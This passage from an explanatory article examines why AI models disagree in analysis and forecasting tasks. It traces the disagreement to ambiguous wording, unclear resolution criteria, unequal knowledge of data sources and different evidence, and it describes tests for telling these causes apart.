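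The two models weighted the readings differently. Sonnet agents split evenly, while 80% of Opus agents chose dollars. If both models find the same trend whenever they use the same measure, as the narrow ranges suggest, the average answers are:

- Sonnet: 0.5 × 6.1 − 0.5 × 4.6 ≈ +0.8% a year
- Opus: 0.8 × 6.1 − 0.2 × 4.6 ≈ +4.0% a year

This gap of 3.2 points comes entirely from the weights, and neither average is close to either of the trends in the data.

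*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) later gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them counted shares. Someone who compared one Codex agent with one Opus agent would therefore find that they reported opposite trends nearly four times in five, which would look like a disagreement between two companies' models over a basic fact about the stock market.

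The agents agreed much better when the question defined its terms. The instructions described the quoted spread, a measure of trading costs, as the difference between the best ask and the best bid price. All 150 Claude agents found that it had narrowed, and the median estimate was a fall of 6.2% a year for both Claude and Codex. The spread and the volume are different quantities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. A controlled test would ask the volume question again with "in shares" added.

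It is sometimes hard to tell whether agents interpret a question differently or only use different methods to answer it. Another question was whether the market had become more efficient, which many agents measured by autocorrelation, or how well one price movement predicts the next. The median trend was +1.6% a year for agents that ignored the sign of the autocorrelation and −0.6% for those that kept it. Two economists could agree on what efficiency means and still disagree about which calculation is better evidence of it. That would be a real disagreement about method, whereas nobody needs to argue about whether "volume" truly means dollars or shares.

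Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would make the agents' estimates converge. Written comments from AI reviewers left the spread of the volume estimates unchanged. Each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports, two of which measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, and the spread was as wide as before.

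Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to imitation, so letting models read each other's answers is a poor way to find out whether they disagree. Counting each switch as a change of mind would have given a total of 136, even though the agents had only changed which quantity they reported.

### Testing for a verbal dispute

Chalmers's method of elimination, which restates the dispute without the contested word, is a better test. Any disagreement that remains counts only if it was part of the original dispute, because two models will almost always disagree about something. The method can fail with very basic words, such as "ought", because there may be no simpler words to replace them.

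The most direct way to restate the volume question is to ask both models whether the number of shares traded per day rose, and then whether the total value of those shares rose. An evaluator who asks only one of these questions chooses a reading for the models and will miss any disagreement under the other reading.

In a second test, the evaluator describes borderline outcomes in full and asks the models whether each one counts. For the measles question, the evaluator might say that the CDC's published count stood at 1,980 on December 31 and rose to 2,010 in January, when the agency added cases that began in December. The models would then say whether the count reached 2,000 by December 31. The description supplies every relevant fact, so different expectations about measles can't affect the answer. If one model consistently says yes and the other no, they are reading the question differently.

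*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to find misunderstandings between people who think they agree. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to "go learn Torch" and the engineer agrees. The lead means old software written in the language Lua, but the engineer prepares to use its successor, PyTorch. To catch such cases, an AI model reads a meeting transcript and writes multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed. Each participant answers alone, and different answers suggest a misunderstanding.

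In 18 real meetings, the questions uncovered an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated conversations in which they had planted misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 found 36% of the hidden disagreements when asked to list them directly, and 58% when it wrote questions for the simulated participants to answer. But more than half of the scored questions revealed no valid disagreement, so someone still has to pick out the useful ones.

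The third test is to ask about each reading separately and calculate how much of the gap comes from the weights. This requires valid clarifications, which *What Is a Clarification?* defines as having only one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Its example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Asking who voiced the snake in the 1967 film meets both conditions, but asking who voiced Mowgli in that film meets only the first.

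The paper also treats two clarifications as equivalent if they have the same answer. This works for questions about names but not for yes-or-no forecasts. If the measles count falls well short of 2,000, the answer is no under both readings, although a model might reasonably have given the two readings very different probabilities. For forecasts, an evaluator can instead treat two readings as different if some possible outcome, such as the borderline case above, would count as a yes under one and a no under the other.

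Evaluators don't have to think of every reading themselves. The paper's method, CircleClar, gets them from the model in three steps:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers it can think of, several times over.
2. For each answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer.
3. It answers each clarified question several times, and the software keeps the original answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

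In seven of twelve comparisons, CircleClar was more accurate than the alternatives at identifying the valid answers a model had learned. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time, and it misses readings of the question that the model never lists. An evaluator comparing two models could run CircleClar on both, then ask each model about every reading that either one listed.

### What clearer instructions can fix

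If ambiguity causes much of the disagreement between models, the models should disagree on the same texts that people do, and clearer instructions should make them agree more. Nakamura and colleagues tested both predictions in their study of political texts. The texts were labelled by three doctoral students, who were also the study's authors. They had no training in the specific tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so they relied only on the written instructions that the 13 models also received.

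Three students labelled 100 texts for each of the 14 original studies. The researchers set aside one student's label and counted a text as clear if the other two students agreed, and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model's label with the one they had set aside, and repeated this for all three students. In the seven studies where the students were most consistent, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

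Guessing would match one of two labels half the time, so 66% isn't very high. The models may have beaten guessing partly because some texts were clear and one student had made a mistake. In the more consistent studies, two randomly drawn model labels also differed more often when the students were split (25%) than when they were unanimous (7.5%).

Because the three authors might share habits that other readers lack, the researchers recruited 165 online workers to label 20 texts from each study: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the second group, so disagreement between models also predicted disagreement among readers other than the authors.

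These results don't prove that the texts were ambiguous, because people who understand the instructions in the same way can still disagree about a difficult text. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. For one task, about adversaries' domestic politics, the researchers wrote a new codebook (the document that defines the labels) with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models' agreement with the students reached between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before.

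The students' improvement is weak evidence, since they had helped write the new rules and were labelling the same texts a second time. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is more convincing. But the study covered only one task, and the researchers didn't compare the new codebook with an equally long one without the clarifications.

Small changes to the prompt also changed most models' labels more often on the texts that divided the students. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the sensitivity to wording described in the previous section. If a model gives two readings similar weight, a slight change of emphasis can switch it from one to the other.

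Disagreement between models can also show researchers which rules to clarify. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two experts who had spent six months developing a codebook for transcripts of tutoring sessions. The researchers had six models label 6,595 remarks using the experts' first draft of the codebook. Experts then labelled some of the remarks that most divided the models and explained their reasons, and an AI model used these explanations to revise the draft. Models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time with the revised draft, compared with 57.8% with the six-month codebook.

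The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the experts who explained their reasons already knew the task well. But their input was clearly necessary. When He and colleagues tried two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert labels, the results were worse than with the unrevised first draft. Models can help find an unclear rule, but they can't work out what its writers intended.

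Some ambiguity will remain after any revision. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range in such cases, counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If 30 of 100 texts clearly criticise an opponent, 50 clearly don't and 20 could go either way, the share that do is between 30% and 50%. For forecasts, the equivalent is to report 70% under reading A and 20% under reading B instead of one blended number.

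The counting task that Boustanifar and Mansouri gave to seven models seems to contradict this, since the measure with the most explicit rules produced the least agreement. One explanation is that the models interpreted the rule correctly but made mistakes applying it. Clear rules remove differences of interpretation, but they often add steps where mistakes can happen. The longer codebook may have hurt Nakamura and colleagues' two small models for the same reason.

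In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash could count about 132 objects before it began to fail, and could handle between 70 and 103 when it also had to apply a rule, such as deleting or recolouring some of them. By comparison, the managers' answers in the earnings calls averaged about 3,900 words, and the models had to count those words as well as the names, dates and sums of money among them.

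Nakamura and colleagues asked for a yes or no, which conceals small errors. If one model finds 40 specific details in a text and another finds 45, both will call the text specific. A rule that seems explicit can also leave a choice open, such as whether a three-word company name counts as one item or three.

An evaluator can tell whether two models interpret a rule differently or just apply it badly by giving them an easier task, such as listing the specific details in a single paragraph. If their lists match but their counts for the full transcript differ, they share the rule and at least one is applying it badly. If one lists "last quarter" as a date and the other doesn't, they interpret the rule differently.

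Models can also disagree about texts that people find clear. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found high disagreement between models about whether sentences were toxic, even when all the human annotators had given the same answer. Those models were older, specially trained classifiers. Still, even when people agree on a question, a disagreement between models may not be about the world, because the models may be unstable or may have learned a different idea of toxicity.

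### Is disagreement a sign of ignorance?

Researchers often use disagreement among models to estimate how little the models know. One common measure is mutual information:

MI = *H*(average of the models' answers) − average of *H*(each model's answers)

*H* is entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out. The measure is therefore high when each model puts nearly all its probability on one answer but the models' answers differ.

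This makes sense when a question has only one right answer, because at most one of the conflicting answers can be correct. It can fail badly when there are several right answers. One question in *The Illusion of Certainty*, by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. If one model always says heat, another fuel and the third oxygen, all three are always right, but mutual information is as high as it can be for three models.

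Tomov and colleagues tested the measure on three small open-weight models. For pairs of questions, they checked whether the models disagreed more on the question where their answers were further from the truth. The models did so in 85% to 87% of pairs of trivia questions with a single answer. On two sets of questions that can have several right answers, they did so in 50% to 51% and 58% to 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

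These last figures depend on a debatable definition of the truth. The researchers estimated how probable each answer should be from how often the fact appears in Wikipedia, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. By that standard, a model that always says "oxygen" is badly wrong, although nobody would mark its answer as a mistake. So the experiment doesn't show how well disagreement predicts plainly false answers to such questions. The fire-triangle case does show that models can disagree completely without any of them lacking knowledge.

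Tomov and colleagues focused on questions where the variety of answers is unavoidable, not on those that a clarification would fix. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared both kinds with ordinary questions. They wrote 539 sets of three questions on matching topics. In each set, one question had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. No single measure of uncertainty worked best for all three kinds. An evaluator who sees only a high uncertainty score can't tell whether to look up the facts, accept several answers or rewrite the question.

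The three models in that study, which had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, rarely asked for the missing detail. They usually picked one interpretation and answered as if the question had been clear. If two such models picked different interpretations, their answers would look like a factual dispute, because neither answer would show that the model had made a choice.

Ignorance and ambiguity can also combine to cause disagreement. *What Is a Clarification?* separates world ambiguity, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only the valid answers a particular model has learned. Asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model that has learned about the 2016 film but not the 1967 one will answer Scarlett Johansson. A model that has learned about both may answer Sterling Holloway. The disagreement comes from a gap in the first model's knowledge,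 but its answer is correct, and it may be more confident than the better-informed model.

The first model gives the 1967 reading zero weight in the mixture formula because it has no knowledge of that film. The part of a gap that comes from the weights can therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as a different use of words. Asking both models about each film by name separates these two causes. If the first model can't name who voiced the snake in 1967, missing knowledge probably explains its choice of film. If both models answer correctly for both films, they interpreted the original question as being about different films.

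Such splits are likely between models of different ability. The paper found that more capable models could answer more of the valid readings, but even the strongest one it tested, GPT-5.5, fell well short of answering all of them. It also cites a 2026 study by Su and Cardie, who found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it is ambiguous, even though they would normally just answer it. Before treating a split as a gap in knowledge, an evaluator can therefore ask each model in a separate request whether the question has more than one reading, and then ask both models to answer every reading that either one names.

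## How do resolution criteria and data sources split forecasters?

Ambiguous resolution criteria can lead models that expect the same events to give different forecasts, as in the measles question. Models can also differ under precise criteria when one knows the named data source better than the other.

### What makes a question resolvable

In April 2026, the prediction market Kalshi asked "What will be the top AI model this month?" One candidate's market would resolve yes if claude-opus-4-6-thinking was the top-ranked AI model at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on April 30, but the rule didn't name a ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that the outcome therefore depended on which ranking the operator chose. Its researchers dropped the market from their betting experiment.

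Decision analysts look for such gaps with the *clairvoyance test*. They imagine someone who knows everything about the future, and ask whether that person could answer the question without asking what it meant. A clairvoyant would know every model's place in every ranking on April 30, but would still have to ask which ranking counts. This version passes the test:

> Will a version of Claude Opus 4.6 have the highest score on the public leaderboard of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on April 30, 2026? A tie for first place counts as yes. If the page does not load at that time, the resolver uses the first version that loads in the next 24 hours. If none loads, the resolver cancels the question. Later corrections to the scores do not count.

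The last three sentences are a rule for missing or revised data, which can matter as much as a definition. For example, Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether US Customs and Border Protection would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. Suppose two models both see a 70% chance that the amount reached 800 pounds and, whatever the amount, an 80% chance that the agency publishes it before the deadline. If a missing report counts as a no, the right forecast is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If a missing report cancels the question, the right forecast is 70%. Two models that assume different rules will be 14 points apart even though they agree on both probabilities.

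A question can pass the clairvoyance test even if no real person can find the answer. A clairvoyant would know exactly how many soldiers died in a battle, but a resolver has to rely on published figures. Bosse and colleagues therefore had one AI agent check that each question's source existed, was free to read, contained the named figure and had not recently changed its method. Another agent judged whether ten people would broadly agree on the outcome after looking at the question and the source.

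### From 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions

These checks came near the end of the process. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for large American companies. AI agents turned them into 14,073 rough questions and rewrote each one with full resolution criteria. Other agents then rated every question for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, and only those with the top rating on all three went forward. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 were left, or about 11% of the drafts.

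Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 was used when they disagreed. An expert who rechecked 100 of the results concluded that three of those questions should have been annulled, but the system had annulled only one of the three.

| | Found in the 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulment | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
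| Wrong results, including missed annulments | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimates are slightly higher than 3% and 4% because the researchers started by assuming that every possible rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the sample, so the first estimate is (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%.

Bosse and colleagues compare this with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Their own rate is probably lower, but the evidence isn't strong. If their true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer such questions about 4% of the time.

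Annulment rates also depend on who makes the decision. The automated system annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, while the expert's results suggest that between 45 and 60 should have been annulled, so most of those were resolved yes or no instead. The researchers attribute this to Gemini, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

All three questions the expert annulled lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Three cases are too few to generalise from. The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent can check a question's wording immediately but can only guess whether a source will publish the right number three months later.

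Expert forecasters also judged 149 of the questions by reading them. They accepted 112, rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That 8% is about twice the estimated annulment rate, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be chance. A question with an unclear term can also resolve without trouble if the outcome gives the same answer under every reasonable reading of the term.

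### Resolvers disagree too

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) argues that resolving a question is closer to checking a fact than to forecasting, because the event has already either happened or not. Even so, three copies of Gemini, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt, disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions.

| Pair of resolvers | Disagreements | Share of questions |
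|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 70 | 4.7% |
| Different prompts (two pairs) | 100 to 102 | 6.7% to 6.8% |

The 70 disagreements are a noise floor for resolution. They reflect both differences in the web pages each copy found and chance in how it replied. Changing the prompt added about 30 more, so about 70% of the disagreements between differently prompted resolvers would probably have happened with identical prompts.

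The effect of the prompt was still too large to be luck. The published counts imply that all three copies gave different answers on about 10 questions. On the other 121, the differently prompted copy was the odd one out about 61 times and each of the other two about 30 times. If the prompt had made no difference, each copy would have been the odd one out about 40 times. Bosse and colleagues tried only one alternative prompt, and another might have had a larger or smaller effect.

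Resolvers can also agree on a wrong answer. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its list under certain orders. Answering it properly requires searching a database. The Gemini copies got it wrong because they found no news of such additions and took that as evidence that there were none.

Models may also differ in how much proof they require. Another question was whether the Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini answered after finding a "last updated" date within that period on the current page. Depending on its prompt, Opus either found archived copies of the page or concluded that it couldn't verify the answer.

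Rare, random resolver errors have little effect on a model's average score. In the introduction's example, where the right probability is 70%, a model that answers 70% has an expected lead of 0.090 in Brier score over one that answers 40%. If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, the lead falls to 0.085.

Resolution errors, like errors in an answer key, matter much more when an evaluator is looking for a good model's failures. Suppose a model gives 97% to many events, and 97% of them happen. If the resolver records 2% of the outcomes wrongly, about 40% of the model's apparent failures will be the resolver's errors.

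### Can AI write good forecasting questions?

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system "matches or exceeds human-curated question quality". Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, is much more critical of AI-written questions. Adler leads the question team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, which gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt asking for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine.

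Adler found faults in all four sets of questions. ChatGPT's questions were often about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Claude's question about changes to sanctions set a 50% threshold without defining how to measure them. Gemini wrote questions as if exact casualty figures were available, and many of Grok's could not be resolved until long after the fighting ended. Claude's question fails the clairvoyance test, but a question about exact casualties can pass it and still be useless, because no source will have the number.

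These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Adler judged what chatbots produced from a single prompt, while Bosse and colleagues discarded almost nine in ten drafts. If many first drafts are poor, a high rejection rate is expected, although the filters also removed questions that were clear but too easy. Adler gives examples rather than a count of failures, and wrote before Bosse and colleagues published.

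Both sides have a commercial interest. Adler writes forecasting questions for a living and admits to not being indifferent to the threat from AI. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which builds AI research and forecasting tools. The company's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* promotes the questions as a benchmark "impossible to saturate". A fairer test would have outside judges rate a mix of human and AI questions without knowing who wrote which.

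### Betting on the ruling

When criteria are unclear, forecasters have to predict how the resolver will rule as well as what will happen. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a case from Polymarket, a prediction market that settles disputed results by a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30, 2025, and trading volume passed $200 million.

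Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others said it wasn't one because it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching jacket and trousers. The token holders ruled that the answer was no. Angry traders complained that the vote was subjective and that too few people controlled it, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

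A forecast on such a market combines two beliefs:

*P*(ruled yes) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(ruled yes | *E*) + [1 − *P*(*E*)] × *P*(ruled yes | not *E*)

Here *E* is the event that Zelensky appears in an outfit like this one, and the vertical bar means "given". Before the summit, traders could disagree about *P*(*E*). Afterwards everyone knew what Zelensky had worn, so *P*(*E*) was 1 and only the ruling was uncertain. A trader could be certain that the outfit was a suit and still give yes only a 20% chance, because the voters might see it differently. If two AI models disagree on a question like this, an evaluator should ask each one what will happen and, as a separate question, how the resolver will rule on it.

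Disputes are rare on Polymarket. Wen and colleagues found 558 among about 140,600 events, or 0.4%. They asked five models with web search to resolve each of the 259 disputes with a final result three times. The models' majority answers matched the final result in 71% to 90% of cases.

Random variation between runs can't explain most of the mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the final result on 31 events, but its answers varied between runs on only 11 of the 259. It therefore gave the same "wrong" answer every time on at least 20 events, presumably because it had different evidence from the voters or read the rules differently. The true match rates may be lower than reported, because the researchers relied on an instruction to use only pre-vote information, and a search could still have returned the result.

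Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could spot future disputes from the rules alone, using 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, flagging 46% of the undisputed events but only 26% of the disputed ones.

The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. But events and wording interact. "Suit" is clear enough for most outfits, and it caused a dispute only because Zelensky wore something in between. A general rating of how clear the rules look will miss this kind of problem, so question writers would probably do better to imagine several borderline outcomes and check that the rules settle each one.

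### When one model knows the source better

Some questions are clearly worded but require knowledge of a particular dataset. The benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the rest from data series such as share prices, interest rates and counts of protests. For each series, software fills in a template with new dates.

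ForecastBench's question templates are narrow. Paleka and colleagues note that every question from one source, DBnomics, is about whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another. They argue that large parts of the benchmark measure skill at predicting a few specific series rather than general forecasting judgment.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how a ForecastBench question can mislead a model. The question asked whether Mont-de-Marsan, in south-west France, would be warmer on later dates than on October 26, 2025, when forecasts were due. ForecastBench prepares its questions ten days early so that people have time to answer them too, so the temperature supplied with this one, 14.4°C, was from October 16. The later dates were to be compared with the temperature on October 26, which was 11.7°C.

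Suppose two models both forecast about 12°C for November 2, with a standard deviation of 3.5°C. The one that compares this with 14.4°C will give a 25% chance of a warmer day, while the one that has looked up the correct figure will give 53%. Their probabilities differ by 28 points even though their weather forecasts are identical.

Other details of a source can have the same effect:

- **Thresholds.** One ForecastBench question asked whether deaths from conflict in Finland over 30 days would be more than ten times "one plus" the usual 30-day average. If the average is zero, a yes takes more than ten deaths. A model that overlooks "one plus" will think that one death is enough.
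- **Definitions.** The forecasting prompt that Bosse and colleagues used warns that two reputable sources gave figures for Ukrainian debt that differed almost fourfold, because they defined it differently.
- **Publication lag.** A model that knows about the CDC's delay in publishing measles cases should expect a lower count on December 31 than one that doesn't.
- **Revisions.** ForecastBench resolves questions about data series to the latest available figure, so an answer can change after the first score. A model that knows a series usually gets revised upwards should allow for that.
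- **Missing days.** Share-price questions on ForecastBench use the previous closing price if the market is shut on the resolution date.

These details can produce large differences in score. On the French temperature questions, Murphy's system scored 60.8 and Cassi, a rival AI system, scored 51.0, on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. Murphy's system looked up the correct starting temperature and used about 14 years of records to calculate how often the station had been warmer than that at the same time of year. It made these forecasts without consulting a language model, so the gap between the two systems is weak evidence of how any language model would forecast French weather.

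### What went wrong in the Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its tournament for forecasting bots, which ran from January to April 2026. It annulled only one of the 100 questions that it also gave to professional forecasters, compared with 29 of the 227 (13%) that it gave to bots alone. Metaculus chose the professionals' questions largely at random, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The ten professionals had three days to forecast each question and could comment on it, which may have helped Metaculus fix problems in time. Metaculus may also have checked those questions more carefully.

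Annulling a question removes it from the scores, but its forecasts can still be informative. If the data source stopped publishing, the bots were all forecasting the same event, and a split between them may be a real disagreement. If Metaculus annulled the question because a term was unclear, the bots may have been forecasting different events. Evaluators who study disagreement should therefore record the reason for each annulment.

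Some bots treated open questions as already settled. On Metaculus, forecasters should assume that the criteria have not yet been met, and the prompt for Metaculus's own bots says so. A bot that isn't told this may count an earlier event of the same kind as resolving the question yes and forecast almost 100%. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, one bot maker reported losing 90 points because of this convention. Another said that a similar mistake caused their bot's worst result, almost twice as bad as the next worst.

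Such mistakes are expensive because Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. When it compares two forecasters on a yes-or-no question, the first one's score is

100 × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened. Suppose the answer turns out to be no. A bot that was 99% sure of yes gave this outcome 1%, and a rival that said 30% gave it 70%. The first bot scores 100 × ln(0.01 / 0.70) ≈ −425. By comparison, a team of the ten best bots lost to the professionals by a total of only about 124 points over 99 questions.

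Forecasters can also differ because one of them gets the units wrong. The maker of nostreambot, a leading bot whose code is public, traced an 80-point loss on one question to a units error. For comparison, 66 points separated ninth place from tenth in the spring tournament.

Combining several forecasts doesn't help if they all share the same misreading. One maker's bot used several supposedly independent predictors, and all of them made the same unjustified assumption about a question's criteria. These explanations come from the bots' makers, many of whom could not run controlled tests. But a units error or a misread convention is usually visible in a bot's written reasoning, so an evaluator can check for one before treating a large gap between forecasts as a difference in judgment.

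### The shared-extract test

To find out whether knowledge of the source explains a split, an evaluator can give both models the same extract from it and ask the question again. The extract should contain:

- recent values, with their dates and units
- the source's own definitions
- its publication schedule and its policy on revisions
- the question's rule for missing data.

The extract should contain nothing dated after the original forecasts, because later data could reveal the answer. For Mont-de-Marsan, it would include the 11.7°C reading and the station's past temperatures for the same time of year.

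Before asking for a new forecast, the evaluator should have each model state the latest value, its unit and the number that would produce a yes. If the models give different answers, at least one of them has misread the extract, and the new forecasts won't be comparable.

An evaluator can add the information in stages to see which part mattered. Suppose two models are 30 points apart on the measles question. The gap falls to 14 points when both receive the CDC's weekly counts, and to 6 when they also receive a note that some December cases will appear in January. The counts then account for about 16 points of the original gap and the note about publication lag for about 8. The remaining 6 could come from noise, different views of the outbreaks or other web research. Any added text can shift a forecast, so the evaluator should also test the effect of adding an extract of similar length from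 an unrelated series.

Supplying documents can also change how a model interprets a question. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) searched for each question's text and gave models up to ten of the resulting news snippets. One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without the snippets, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and correctly answered yes. But most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With these in the prompt, the model answered no, because registration for the show opens months before March.

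Karkar and Chopra call this *definition drift*. They describe one case and don't say how often it happens. Writing out the programme's full name would probably have prevented it, since the search would have found better pages and the model would have been less likely to misread them.

The shared-extract test carries less risk of drift because the text comes from the source named in the criteria, not from a keyword search. Researchers can still check for drift by asking each model to say in a sentence what the question is about, before and after it reads the extract. If a model's description changes, its new forecast may answer a different question. Two models that both received the trucking pages might even agree only because both misread the question.

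## Do the models still disagree when given the same evidence?

When AI systems run their own web searches, their forecasts may differ only because they found different pages. *One Shot Is Not Enough*, a 2026 blog post by the maker of a bot in a Metaculus tournament, gives an example. In March the bot had to forecast whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least 10 new cases before May 1. It searched once, found how many cases the court accepts in a typical term, calculated that 15 to 18 were likely in the time left, and answered 76.4%. But the court accepts cases at different rates through the year, and the bot's maker thinks a forecaster who had read the court's records would have said 10% to 15%. Two copies of one model could therefore differ by more than 60 points if only one found those records.

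The maker then had the bot search in several rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. A model condenses the findings into a brief, and ten AI forecasters read it and forecast separately. If their forecasts are too far apart, the bot uses another model as a supervisor. The bot used its supervisor on 21% of questions with one round of searches, but on only 6% with several rounds. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, in which a supervisor reconciles forecasts that differ.

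The bot forecast about 300 questions under each system, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets of questions were different, and the second may have been easier to agree on. The maker also worries that the brief steers all ten forecasters towards one conclusion, so that they agree because they read the same summary, even where the evidence is unclear.

### One research file for every model

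An evidence-matched comparison removes the differences between searches by giving every model the same research file, with web search turned off.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models in this way on 1,367 events, most of them in sport. GPT-4o searched the web for each event, and every model received the news it found along with current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. Brier scores for the five highlighted models ranged from 0.184 for GPT-5 to 0.219 for Llama 4 Scout, so models given the same evidence made different forecasts. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast near 100%, even when the market price was that high, which may reflect how it uses numbers rather than a different view of the events.

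The market prices in the evidence make agreement hard to interpret. A price of 80 cents for a contract that pays a dollar is an 80% forecast, and models can agree by copying it. In a test on 100 events, models did almost as well on average with only the prices as with both the prices and the news. Evaluators who want to study disagreement should keep prices and other people's forecasts out of the evidence they give the models.

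A more serious weakness of a shared file is that it hides differences in how models choose evidence, which is part of a forecaster's judgment. A model that looks up the Supreme Court's past spring sessions accounts for something about the question that a model looking up yearly totals misses.

Evaluators can measure it by swapping files. Suppose two models do their own research on the measles question and answer 70% and 40%. The evaluator saves both files and has each model forecast from each one, in fresh sessions:

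| | Model 1's file | Model 2's file |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 70% | 58% |
| **Model 2** | 54% | 40% |

When the models read the same file, they are 16 or 18 points apart, depending on the file, for an average of 17. Changing the file moves Model 1 by 12 points and Model 2 by 14, an average of 13. The two averages always add up to the original gap, here 30 points. So about 13 points come from differences in the research and 17 from differences in how the models interpret it. Bosse and colleagues filled in one cell of such a table when they gave Gemini 3 Pro the research that GPT-5 had collected.

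Whether the 13 points count as disagreement depends on why the files differ. If Model 2's search missed a report by chance, repeating the research will probably fix it. If Model 1 always looks for weekly case counts and Model 2 always looks for expert commentary, they differ in which evidence they prioritize. Logs of what each model finds help distinguish the two cases. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tests forecasting agents, uses such logs to estimate how much new evidence was available to one model, by averaging the amount that the other models noted.

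The averages can also hide a difference in how models use a file. In *RAP* (2026), AI agents predicted shifts in research attention, and the effect of swapping one investigation for another depended on the model. An evaluator should therefore publish all four forecasts. Measuring the effect of added material that favours neither side also helps. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) studies how misleading news affects small models' forecasts. To measure this neutral effect, it adds five balanced articles to each question, and it then subtracts the effect.

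### Does the gap recur on linked questions?

If two models really expect different things, they should also differ on closely related questions. Suppose one model expects about 2,130 measles cases and the other about 1,940, and both are equally unsure, with a standard deviation of 250. Their forecasts for three thresholds would be:

| Count reaches | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 91% | 71% | 20 points |
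| 2,000 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 2,200 | 39% | 15% | 24 points |

If the models instead agreed at 1,800 and 2,200 but differed by 30 points at 2,000, they would have to assign very different probabilities to counts within that narrow range. An evaluator should look for a problem with the original question before concluding that the models disagree about measles.

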